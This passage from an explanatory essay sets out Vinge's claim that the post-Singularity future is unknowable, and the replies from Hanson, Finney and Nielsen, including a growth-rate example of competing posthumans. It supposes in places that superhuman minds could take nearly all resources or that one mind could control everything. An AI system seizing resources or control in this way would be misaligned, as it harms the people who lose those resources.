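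Vinge suggested, more modestly, that if people could follow the rule, that might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. It would at least be one example of a powerful species being kind without getting anything in return. So far people's record is mixed, since they spend a great deal on some animals and keep others in very poor conditions to save money.

### Ranking the dangers of an unknowable future

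Vinge told *Wired* that everything beyond the Singularity was "completely unknowable", yet he had described its best and worst cases two years earlier. These claims do not necessarily conflict, because he could rank possible futures by how bad they would be without knowing which to expect.

Vinge considered some outcomes more likely than others. In the 1993 talk, he called some of the cruder physical abuses implausible. In September 1998, he listed the outcomes he thought most probable, though he said that betting was "really foolish". He put a very sudden Singularity that emerged from distributed computer systems first, and no Singularity at all, because people failed to manage complex software, second. His advice that people should try to start the change well also assumes that some starting points lead to better results than others, and nobody would have a reason to prefer one if the future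 were completely unknowable.

Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking about what came next. In reply, Vinge retreated to the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be less understandable than past progress. He even thought that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death". This position is consistent but much less dramatic. Hanson gave up debating the concept and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

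People may be able to predict more than the milder claim suggests. Hal Finney, another participant in the debate, pointed out that even insects predict human behavior in a limited way. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them because some people try to catch them, and cockroaches do very well in human houses. Finney thought people might similarly predict simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. This offers little reassurance, because people could still fail to foresee serious dangers, just as cockroaches could not have predicted insecticide.

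Physics sets limits as well. Vinge had once suggested that any goal humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the Singularity, but he accepted that Nielsen had found counterexamples. For instance, a superhuman mind presumably still could not send a message faster than light.

Finney also thought that Hanson's reasoning about selection might yield predictions of this simple kind. Suppose that one posthuman in a hundred wants to expand as fast as possible and increases its resources by 10% a year, while the others manage 5%. If they all start with equal resources, the fast growers will own half of all resources after about a century and 99% after two. An outsider could predict this from the growth rates without knowing what any of the posthumans are thinking.

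Economics gives another reason to expect some continuity. Hanson argued that people have always had more ideas than they could put into practice, and that the speed at which the world can absorb changes has long limited growth. He calculated that even if total computing power determined progress and kept growing at its rate at the time, the economy would still take about two years to double. It would be 32 times as large after a decade, which would transform nearly everything, but people could foresee the change from the growth trend.

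Selection requires competitors, so it would not operate if a single mind controlled everything. The idea would also be harder to apply to minds that merge and split, because it would be unclear which minds were competing, although bacteria swap genes and still evolve. Even if the minds that expand fastest did end up with nearly all the resources, we could infer little from that about how they would treat people, who would want some of those resources.
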